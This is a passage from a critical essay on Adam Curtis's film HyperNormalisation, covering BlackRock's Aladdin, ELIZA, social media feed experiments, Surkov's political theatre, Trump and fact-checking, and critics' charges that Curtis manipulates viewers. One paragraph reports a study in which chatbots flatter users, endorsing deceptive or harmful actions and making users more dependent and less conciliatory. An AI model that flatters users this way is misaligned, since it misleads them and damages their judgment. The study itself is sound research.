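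Aladdin is less independent than Curtis suggests. It records everything a client owns and estimates how the price of each bond or share would change if, for example, interest rates rose by one percentage point or the crash of 2008 happened again. It also processes trades and keeps the accounts. It produces ranges and probabilities, and human managers mostly decide what to do about them. Curtis's more dramatic version resembles the BlackRock advertisement he plays, in which one speaker after another announces "I am Aladdin" and promises to avert 3,000 disasters that day. He rightly finds the advertisement creepy but seems to have believed its claims.

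Curtis says that Aladdin guides $15 trillion, or 7% of the world's wealth. *The Economist* had published almost the same figures in December 2013, but gave the 7% as a share of the world's financial assets, which leave out most houses and land. The total has probably grown a great deal since then. BlackRock itself managed about $5 trillion when the film came out and about $14 trillion at the end of 2025. It no longer publishes a total for Aladdin, which many other investors also use, but in 2020 the *Financial Times* counted $21.6 trillion from only about a third of the clients. A better reason to worry about Aladdin than any Curtis gives is that, if so many investors rely on similar calculations, they may all try to sell at once. A tool that makes each of them safer could therefore make the whole market less stable.

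Curtis also links the data centre to Prozac, which is one of his looser connections. The centre is near Wenatchee, in Washington State, where, he says, more people took Prozac than in almost any other American town. He treats both as signs of a craving for stability. But data centres go to that area for its cheap hydroelectric power, and the town owed its reputation for Prozac largely to one enthusiastic psychologist in the early 1990s.

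Curtis then says the system is flawed because "not everything can be predicted by reading data from the past". His example is Akio Kashiwagi, a Japanese gambler who won millions at one of Donald Trump's casinos in 1990. Trump asked for help from Jess Marcum, a mathematician who had studied radar and nuclear weapons before turning to gambling. Marcum proposed that Kashiwagi bring $12 million to the baccarat table and play at around $200,000 a hand until he had either doubled the money or lost it all. In the film, Marcum's model predicts that Kashiwagi "had to lose", and after five days he is $10 million down. Someone hacked Kashiwagi to death in his kitchen before he could pay his debt.

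Leaving out ties, a standard bet at baccarat wins with probability *p* of about 0.493 and loses with probability *q* of about 0.507. A player who starts with *N* units and bets one at a time will double them before losing them all with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*N*). The odds on a single hand are close to even, but Kashiwagi had 60 units, which reduced his chance of doubling them to about 16%. Marcum's plan was to keep him playing long enough for the small disadvantage on each hand to add up. This gave the casino odds of roughly five to one, though Kashiwagi could still have won.

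The story also doesn't quite illustrate the flaw Curtis describes. Marcum based his prediction on the rules of baccarat rather than on past data, and it came true. It did not cover whether Kashiwagi would pay. Trump could not have foreseen the murder, but any lender knows that gamblers sometimes default. BlackRock provides a better example. In 2006 it joined in buying Stuyvesant Town, a huge Manhattan housing complex, for $5.4 billion, expecting rents to keep rising. The tenants sued, New York's highest court ruled in 2009 that the owners had wrongly removed rent controls from thousands of flats, and the owners gave up the property a few months later.

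The Register lists another figure in the film who had thought hard about prediction, Judea Pearl, although it introduces him only as the father of Daniel Pearl, the American journalist whom jihadists murdered in Pakistan in 2002. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who, in the 1980s, developed Bayesian networks, which let a computer work out how likely something is from incomplete evidence. He therefore belongs to both of Curtis's main stories, about machines and about terrorism. Although he had helped to build the technology, he later criticized systems that only find patterns. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie argue that data alone can't show what would happen if someone intervened to change things, which is a more exact version of Curtis's objection.

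### ELIZA

Curtis says that computer scientists accidentally discovered a better way to reassure people. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence and ELIZA replied, usually by rewording it.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans from left to right for keywords and finds "you". One of the templates stored under that word fits any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me", and it splits this one into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule drops the first part, keeps "hate", changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "admire" the same way as "hate", because it has no information about what either word means. When it finds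 no keyword, it prints a phrase such as "please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

The film uses part of a conversation that Weizenbaum published in 1966, between ELIZA and a young woman whose boyfriend had made her talk to it. The conversation appears to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers recovered ELIZA's original code and ran it again, and the program reproduced the published dialogue except in two places.

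According to Curtis, Weizenbaum was so disillusioned with artificial intelligence that he built ELIZA to parody it. But in his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum presents the program as a tool for studying conversation, and gives a practical reason for imitating a therapist: a psychiatrist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world" without seeming stupid. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he did use the word "parody", but for the program's imitation of a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he also said he might have chosen a bartender instead if he had thought about it for ten more minutes.

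Curtis's mistake is understandable, since Weizenbaum had mocked artificial intelligence before he wrote ELIZA. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reprints a 1962 passage in which Weizenbaum says that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is out to fool people. He proposed measuring success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. But he also hoped that a later ELIZA would model its user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, which suggests that he didn't mean the program only as a joke. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum wanted to study how people interpret computers, and found an outline of such experiments in his archive. Weizenbaum never carried them out. He made his sharpest attacks on the field after seeing how people reacted to ELIZA.

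The most famous reaction came from his secretary, who had watched him build the program but still asked him to leave the room after two or three exchanges with it. Curtis concludes that "in an age of individualism" people feel secure when they have themselves reflected back to them. Her behaviour fits Curtis's wider theme, because she knew that the program understood nothing and carried on anyway. But a few anecdotes can't show what makes people feel secure, let alone connect it to an age of individualism. Curtis also uses one quotation misleadingly. In the film, the remark that a computer doesn't "burn out, look down on you, or try to have sex with you" sounds like praise from a satisfied user, but it came from Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist promoting his own therapy software.

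Weizenbaum had a different explanation. He wrote that the user keeps up a "sense of being heard and understood" by imagining that the other party has knowledge and insight. On this view, people wanted a listener and would have been disappointed by a program that obviously just repeated their words back to them. Another of Weizenbaum's concerns would have supported Curtis's argument better. In a passage from 1972 quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he warned that no human would be responsible any more for "what the machine says", which would leave nobody to argue with. Curtis describes the bankers of New York in much the same way, as people who claimed only to speak for the market.

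### Bubbles

In the film, AI researchers drew on the lesson of ELIZA to build "intelligent agents" that watch what people do, predict what they will want and surround them with it, creating "a safe bubble". King (2026), in *Living in Hypernormalised Times*, sums up Curtis's view of social media as "only a mirror constructed out of our past browsing habits". The history is doubtful, because recommendation systems did not grow out of ELIZA. Many of the early ones found other customers with similar tastes and suggested what those people had liked, so a user could discover something new.

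Researchers have since tested the bubble by changing what people see. Before the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The typical American user got about half of all posts from like-minded sources and only about 15% from sources on the other side. For three months, the team cut the like-minded share by about a third for randomly chosen users in a sample of 23,377. Those users saw more varied views and less uncivil language, but their answers on eight measures of political attitudes, including polarisation, hardly changed. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and Meta was taking emergency measures against misinformation around the election.

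Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues and became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues Republicans cared about. They also started following conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Switching away from the algorithm had no comparable effect. The findings are awkward for Curtis, because a feed that only reflected users' views back to them would not have changed those views.

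For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues worked without the company's help, giving 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. If the volunteers had been in soothing bubbles, their feeds would have contained little hostility to remove. The results fit the idea of a safe bubble much less well than they fit Curtis's own observation, late in the film, that angry people click more.

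### What Curtis says about AI

Curtis has been sceptical of AI for at least a decade. In 2016 he told The Register that much of it was "an imaginative projection onto machines". This is close to Weizenbaum's view that ELIZA's users supplied the intelligence themselves. In *What Does The Future Hold?* (2021), he told Brooks that the idea that data can reveal more about reality than humans know was a great myth of the age. People who believe it, he said, accept the system as it is and never ask who designed it or in whose interest. He also wondered whether Google's claims to target people precisely were "a bit of a con". If they were, the intelligent agents in his own film were weaker than he had made them sound. By 2025, in interviews about *Shifty*, he described AI as a kind of haunting, in which machines take what people have already written and pictured and play it back to them.

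The idea of AI as a mirror has gained support since 2016. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is better evidence for Curtis's claim than anything he took from ELIZA, though companies can train a model to flatter less.

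Recent results count against the idea that AI can only replay the past. In October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each with three options. It said that in the worst case the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential rate. An internal Claude model found the core of this refutation with no human input. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that OpenAI's version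 came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Researchers had relied on the hypothesis in many papers, so a machine that only repeated what people had written would have repeated the hypothesis too. The result is weaker evidence against Curtis's point about prediction, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check a forecast of what a court, a crowd or a murderer will do.

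## Surkov, Trump and the charge that Curtis also manipulates

According to Curtis, the bankers and the computer systems met so little resistance because the people who should have opposed them had stopped trying to gain power. He applies this argument to the artists of the 1970s, the protesters of 2011 and the liberals who expressed their anger at Donald Trump online in 2016. He thinks Trump and the Kremlin adviser Vladislav Surkov understood the fake world better than its opponents did. Several critics have charged that Curtis, like Trump and Surkov, manipulates his audience.

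### Patti Smith, Jane Fonda and the self

In International Times' *Adam Curtis Interview*, Curtis explained why he used the singer Patti Smith in the film. He reads her memoir, *Just Kids*, as being about people who avoided organised movements because joining one did not suit how they felt about themselves. They expressed their dissatisfaction as individuals instead. Companies then noticed that they could make more money by selling people many ways to express themselves than by selling everyone the same thing. Smith's sincerity made no difference, he says, because people only have power "if you come together in a big group".

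Curtis's model of commitment is the civil rights movement, in which, he says, young white activists went to the American South and gave themselves up to the cause for nearly ten years. He contrasts them with the Londoners who, as he describes it, marched against the Iraq War in 2003, then went home and had a chai latte. But Black Southerners built the movement, largely through their own churches and organisations, and most of the white volunteers came in the 1960s, many for a single summer. Curtis is arguing that people need to organise, so it is odd that his example leaves out the people who did so.

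The film's treatment of Jane Fonda is worse. Curtis cuts between her exercise video and the execution of Romania's communist rulers, Nicolae and Elena Ceaușescu, to suggest that socialists had given up on the world and were working on their bodies instead. Fonda's customers may have been retreating into themselves, but she started the exercise business to raise money for the Campaign for Economic Democracy, a Californian group she had founded with her husband, Tom Hayden. By her account, it brought the group about $17 million. The group campaigned for rent control and against nuclear power, and Hayden won a seat in the state assembly in 1982, the year the video came out.

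New York's artists also organised when they had to. Many joined ACT UP, a group founded in 1987 to demand faster access to AIDS treatments. Its members besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and helped to change how the United States tests and approves drugs.

Curtis is right that collective organisation declined. About a quarter of American workers belonged to a union in the early 1970s, and about a tenth did in 2016. But employers, changes in the law and the loss of factory jobs probably contributed more to this decline than the turn to individual self-expression that Curtis illustrates with Patti Smith.

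### Occupy and Tahrir Square

Occupy Wall Street protesters took over a small Manhattan park in September 2011 and ran it through open assemblies, without leaders, until police cleared it two months later. Curtis thinks they mistook their way of organising for a goal. In Museo Reina Sofía's *Adam Curtis*, he calls this "confusing an engineering process with the vision of a future world". Even the hostile reviewer in the Socialist Party's *Documentary* agrees that the lack of an end goal hurt Occupy.

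However, some opponents of the system did have a programme. Jonathan Cook's blog post *Adam Curtis* points out that the film mentions neither Bernie Sanders nor Jeremy Corbyn. When the film came out, Sanders, whose organisers included Occupy veterans, had just won about 13 million votes in the Democratic primaries, and Labour members had re-elected Corbyn as leader three weeks earlier. Curtis could still call their opposition ineffective, since neither man went on to lead a government, but he could not say that they had no picture of a different society.

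Curtis explains the failure of Egypt's revolution in the same way, but Cook has a better explanation. Cook argues that decades of repression had left the secular protesters with little organisation, and that the army never gave up power. When Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011, a council of generals took over. The generals restricted the presidency's powers in June 2012, just as Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood was winning the office, and the army removed him a year later. The Brotherhood lost even though it had a large organisation and a clear picture of the society it wanted.

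Tunisia's protesters had no more of an agreed plan than Egypt's, but the Tunisian army was small and stayed out of politics, and by 2014 the country had a democratic constitution. Its democracy has since decayed under President Kais Saied, but it lasted far longer than Egypt's.

Cook goes further and says the generals let Morsi govern so that he would discredit himself. That is harder to show, and Morsi did much of the damage to his reputation himself, notably by decreeing in November 2012 that no court could overrule him.

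Curtis also gives the internet too much credit for filling Tahrir Square. The Socialist Party's reviewer notes that the Egyptian state shut down the internet and the movement carried on. The shutdown began just before 28 January 2011, the day protesters drove the police off the streets of Cairo.

The last failed opponents Curtis describes are the liberals who attacked Trump online. He says their attacks only brought the platforms more clicks. There is decent evidence that platforms profit from anger. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Curtis's argument also requires that the anger had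 no effect on politics, which the study doesn't show.

### Surkov's theatre

Surkov studied theatre directing and worked in public relations before joining the Kremlin in 1999. He managed domestic politics there for most of the next twelve years. Curtis says Surkov turned politics into theatre by backing anti-fascist youth groups, neo-Nazi skinheads, human rights groups and parties that opposed Vladimir Putin, and then letting people know he was doing so. Curtis told International Times that Russian voters therefore have "absolutely no idea" whether a party is real or fake.

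This portrait comes largely from Peter Pomerantsev, a Kyiv-born British writer who worked in Moscow television in the 2000s. In *Putin's Rasputin*, a 2011 essay for the London Review of Books, he described a strategy of power that keeps changing shape to keep the opposition confused. Curtis uses this description in the film without naming Pomerantsev.

Pomerantsev in turn drew on Surkov's fiction. The novel *Almost Zero* (2009) appeared under the name Natan Dubovitsky, which is based on the surname of Surkov's wife. Its hero is a publicist who buys writing from poor authors and sells it to officials who want to pass it off as their own. Surkov wrote a preface calling the author a hack, and later said the novel was the best book he had ever read.

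The phrase "non-linear war" comes from *Without Sky*, a short story that Surkov published under the same pen name in March 2014, days before Russia annexed Crimea. The narrator remembers a future war in which four coalitions all fight each other, and towns change sides in the middle of a battle. As a child he was injured by the fighting above his village, which left him able to see only in two dimensions and understand only simple statements. He and others like him are planning a revolt against people who can cope with complexity. The story fits Curtis's argument well, but he uses only the phrase. He takes it to mean a war waged so that opponents can't tell what is going on, while in the story it mostly refers to the number of sides.

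Specialists tend to give Surkov less importance than Curtis does. Andrew Wilson's *Virtual Politics* (2005) describes an industry of consultants who had been inventing parties and candidates across the former Soviet Union since the 1990s, so Surkov was practising an established trade. In *All the Kremlin's Men*, the Russian journalist Mikhail Zygar portrays Putin's circle as improvising from one crisis to the next. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that rulers like the early Putin survive mainly by persuading people that they govern well. On that view, most Russians accepted Putin more because their incomes were rising than because they were confused.

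The parliamentary election of December 2011 was a fair test of Surkov's system. Alexei Navalny, the opposition campaigner, urged Russians to vote for any party except Putin's United Russia, even the ones the Kremlin controlled. Voters could do this without knowing which parties were fake. United Russia's official share fell from 64% to 49%, tens of thousands of people protested that even this result was fraudulent, and Putin and President Medvedev moved Surkov out of the Kremlin before the end of the month. Afterwards the government relied more on prosecutions and prison.

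Surkov returned in 2013 as Putin's adviser on Ukraine. About a week after the film's release, Ukrainian hackers published thousands of emails from his office, which Alya Shandra and Robert Seely analysed in *The Surkov Leaks* (2019). The emails describe paid protests, friendly media and candidates for office in the separatist regions. Curtis was therefore right that Surkov staged politics in Ukraine. But the staging had a practical aim: to weaken the government in Kyiv and pull the country back towards Moscow. When that failed, Russia invaded in 2022, two years after Surkov lost the job.

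The link to Syria is weaker, because Surkov's official duties never included it. Curtis says of the Russians in Syria that "no one really knows what they want". Cook calls this puerile and says that Russia obviously wanted to keep an ally in power. He also says that Russia was holding back jihadists, which is close to Moscow's own justification, but he is right about Russia's main aim. Russia had a naval base in Syria, and its aircraft mostly bombed the rebels who threatened Assad.

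### Trump and the fact-checkers

Curtis begins Trump's story in bankrupt New York, where the young developer saw that there were "other ways to get vast amounts of money out of the state". In 1976 the city gave him a forty-year tax break to turn the decaying Commodore Hotel into a Grand Hyatt. By 2016, according to the *New York Times*, the tax break had cost the city about $360 million. Curtis includes the deal in his account of bankers replacing politicians, but elected officials approved it, and Trump's father had known the mayor for years.

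Forty years later, in Curtis's account, Trump did in America what Surkov had done in Russia. He mixed the language of Occupy with that of the far right, and he said things that bore no relation to reality, which his audience knew and did not mind. Curtis says Trump "defeated journalism" because journalists kept exposing his lies and it no longer mattered.

Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested something very close to this during the campaign (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2019). In one experiment, people read Trump's claim in his convention speech that crime was rising, and some of them, chosen at random, also read that FBI figures showed a long-term fall. In a second, people who had been following the first presidential debate saw Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Ohio and Michigan, with or without official figures showing that unemployment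 there had dropped. Both corrections made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how much they liked him.

So corrections did change what people thought was true, which Curtis's claim would not lead us to expect, but they didn't change support, which is roughly what he predicted. Correcting more false statements may have slightly more effect. When Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed Americans fact-checked statements from one politician, many more of them false than true, people's opinion of that politician fell, but only by a tiny amount.

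A more ordinary explanation than Surkov's theatre is that voters care about more than honesty. In the 2016 exit polls, only about a third of voters called Trump honest and trustworthy, yet 46% voted for him. Many presumably wanted conservative judges or less immigration and put up with the rest. But *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (2018), by Oliver Hahl, Minjae Kim and Ezra Zuckerman Sivan, gives Curtis some support. It found that people who thought a political system illegitimate could see a candidate who told obvious lies as more authentic, because he was defying the establishment's rules.

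Later events fit Curtis's account less well, because Trump's lie about the 2020 election depended on people believing it. After he lost, he said that Democrats had stolen the election, and in many polls about two-thirds of Republicans agreed that Biden had not won legitimately.

### The film's admirers and critics

Brandon Harris, in *The New Yorker*, called *HyperNormalisation* "a searching and essential document of our times". The Independent's *HyperNormalisation review (Adam Curtis, BBC iPlayer)* noted that most of the film's events were already well known, and praised Curtis for putting them in a new context. That context is valuable because news reports rarely connect Lebanon, Wall Street and Silicon Valley. But admirers and critics often describe the same cuts. Even Harris saw "corners that have been cut", as Deamer quotes him.

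The List's *TV review HyperNormalisation by Adam Curtis BBC iPlayer* gives a good example of the alleged manipulation. Curtis tells viewers that the control desk of the drone that hit Gaddafi's convoy and the server that held the video of his killing were less than ten miles apart, in the desert outside Las Vegas. The fact is striking but explains nothing about Libya, the internet or drones, and the reviewer complains that the editing makes the two places feel connected.

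David Jenkins (2016) made this complaint most sharply in *The dirty tricks and shady tactics of Adam Curtis*, accusing Curtis of using "smoke and mirrors to attack the smoke and mirrors". He argued that Curtis persuades through tone, almost never says "maybe", and lumps together "the people" and "politicians" just as the leaders he criticises do. Phil Harrison, in The Quietus, liked the film much more but wondered whether Curtis was "just another master manipulator". He was puzzled by the casino story in the middle until Trump returned at the end, and concluded that Curtis had included it purely as a device. He also asked whether the film might work like ELIZA, by reflecting its viewers' opinions back at them.

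Cook thinks the simplification has a political effect. If Bush and Blair merely fell for a story about evil masterminds, they meant well, and nobody needs to ask about oil or arms sales. This is a serious objection to the film's account of Iraq. But Cook is careless too. He says the informant with the glass containers was Curveball, the defector who lied to German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories, when they were different sources. He also ends with a simpler picture than any in Curtis, dividing the world into those with power and wealth and those without.

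The Adam Smith Institute, on the free-market right, mocks Curtis in *HyperDramatisation* for treating ordinary politics as a revelation, and asks whether viewers knew "that governments lie". Ella Whelan, writing in spiked, objects that he set the Brexit vote beside footage of the blood-soaked heroine of *Carrie*, when in her view people had voted for more democracy. Curtis is closer to Whelan in interviews. He told International Times that liberals who blamed stupid voters for Brexit and Trump were themselves stupid, because they had lost.

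Scholars have been kinder, perhaps because the films are useful for teaching. Scarth, who uses them in his history courses, finds that Curtis attacks grand theories and then supplies one of his own. The films begin by debunking a myth and end with a "suspiciously satisfying and tidy conclusion". He leaves open whether the all-knowing narrator is a joke about documentaries. Brett Nicholls, who treats Curtis as a polemicist challenging the competence of political elites, is writing a book about him, according to the University of Otago's *Book to study Adam Curtis and political power* (2026).

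Deamer offers the most ambitious defence. He borrows from Nietzsche the idea that all truths are illusions, and that the better ones are openly presented as illusions. He argues that the film's confusing structure does this, making it more truthful than a clear report would be. But Curtis admits very little in the narration, and Deamer, who accepts that "not all illusions are truths", doesn't explain how to tell which ones are. Deamer also writes that the flying saucers of the 1970s were "in actual fact" military aircraft, a claim Curtis had hedged. That a scholar writing about truth and lies could come away from the film more certain than its narrator gives some support to Jenkins's point about tone.

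Looking back after ten years, King thinks events have made the film's subjects more important, but he also identifies how it wins viewers' trust. Curtis shows footage that broadcasters never used, such as the young Gaddafi placing his cap carefully on a car seat. Viewers feel they are being shown what happens behind the scenes, and they extend their trust in the pictures to Curtis's much more debatable interpretation. King adds that anyone who claims to unmask illusions invites the question of why he is immune to them.

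### Curtis's answer

Curtis does not deny manipulating his audience. When Gorton (2016) asked him about the charge in *Adam Curtis on power in a post-truth world*, he replied, "I'm showing you that I'm doing it." He said his colleagues also manipulate their audiences but pretend they don't. He insisted that "the facts are true" and that the argument and the emotion are his own. Three years earlier, in a passage quoted in BFI's *Culture is a smokescreen*, he had described his aim as journalism that makes "an imaginative leap" and shows how separate scandals belong to one system of power.

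This is a fair defence of the music and the editing, because viewers can tell that the synthesiser under a Kissinger clip was added. But the obvious style doesn't alert them to what Curtis has left out, such as the Berlin court's verdict on the discotheque bombing or where Fonda's money went. Some of the film's factual claims are also false.

Curtis's defence also fits poorly with his account of Surkov. He considers Surkov brilliant for telling everyone what he was doing, which left them more confused than before. If so, it's hard to see why Curtis's own openness about manipulation should reassure anyone.

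The charge that Curtis manipulates viewers does not refute his thesis. He can be right that politicians simplify the world even if he does so himself, and the evidence about Libya or Russia is just as strong or weak whoever presents it. But the charge does remove one common reason for believing him, the feeling while watching that everything fits together, because he could produce that feeling whether or not his argument was true.

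The charge also weakens Curtis's claim about the motive behind the fake world. He simplifies because his story is complicated and he wants people to keep watching, and he seems to believe most of it. Reagan's speechwriters could have said the same of themselves. If that was true of them, the fake world could have come about without a plan to hang on to power.
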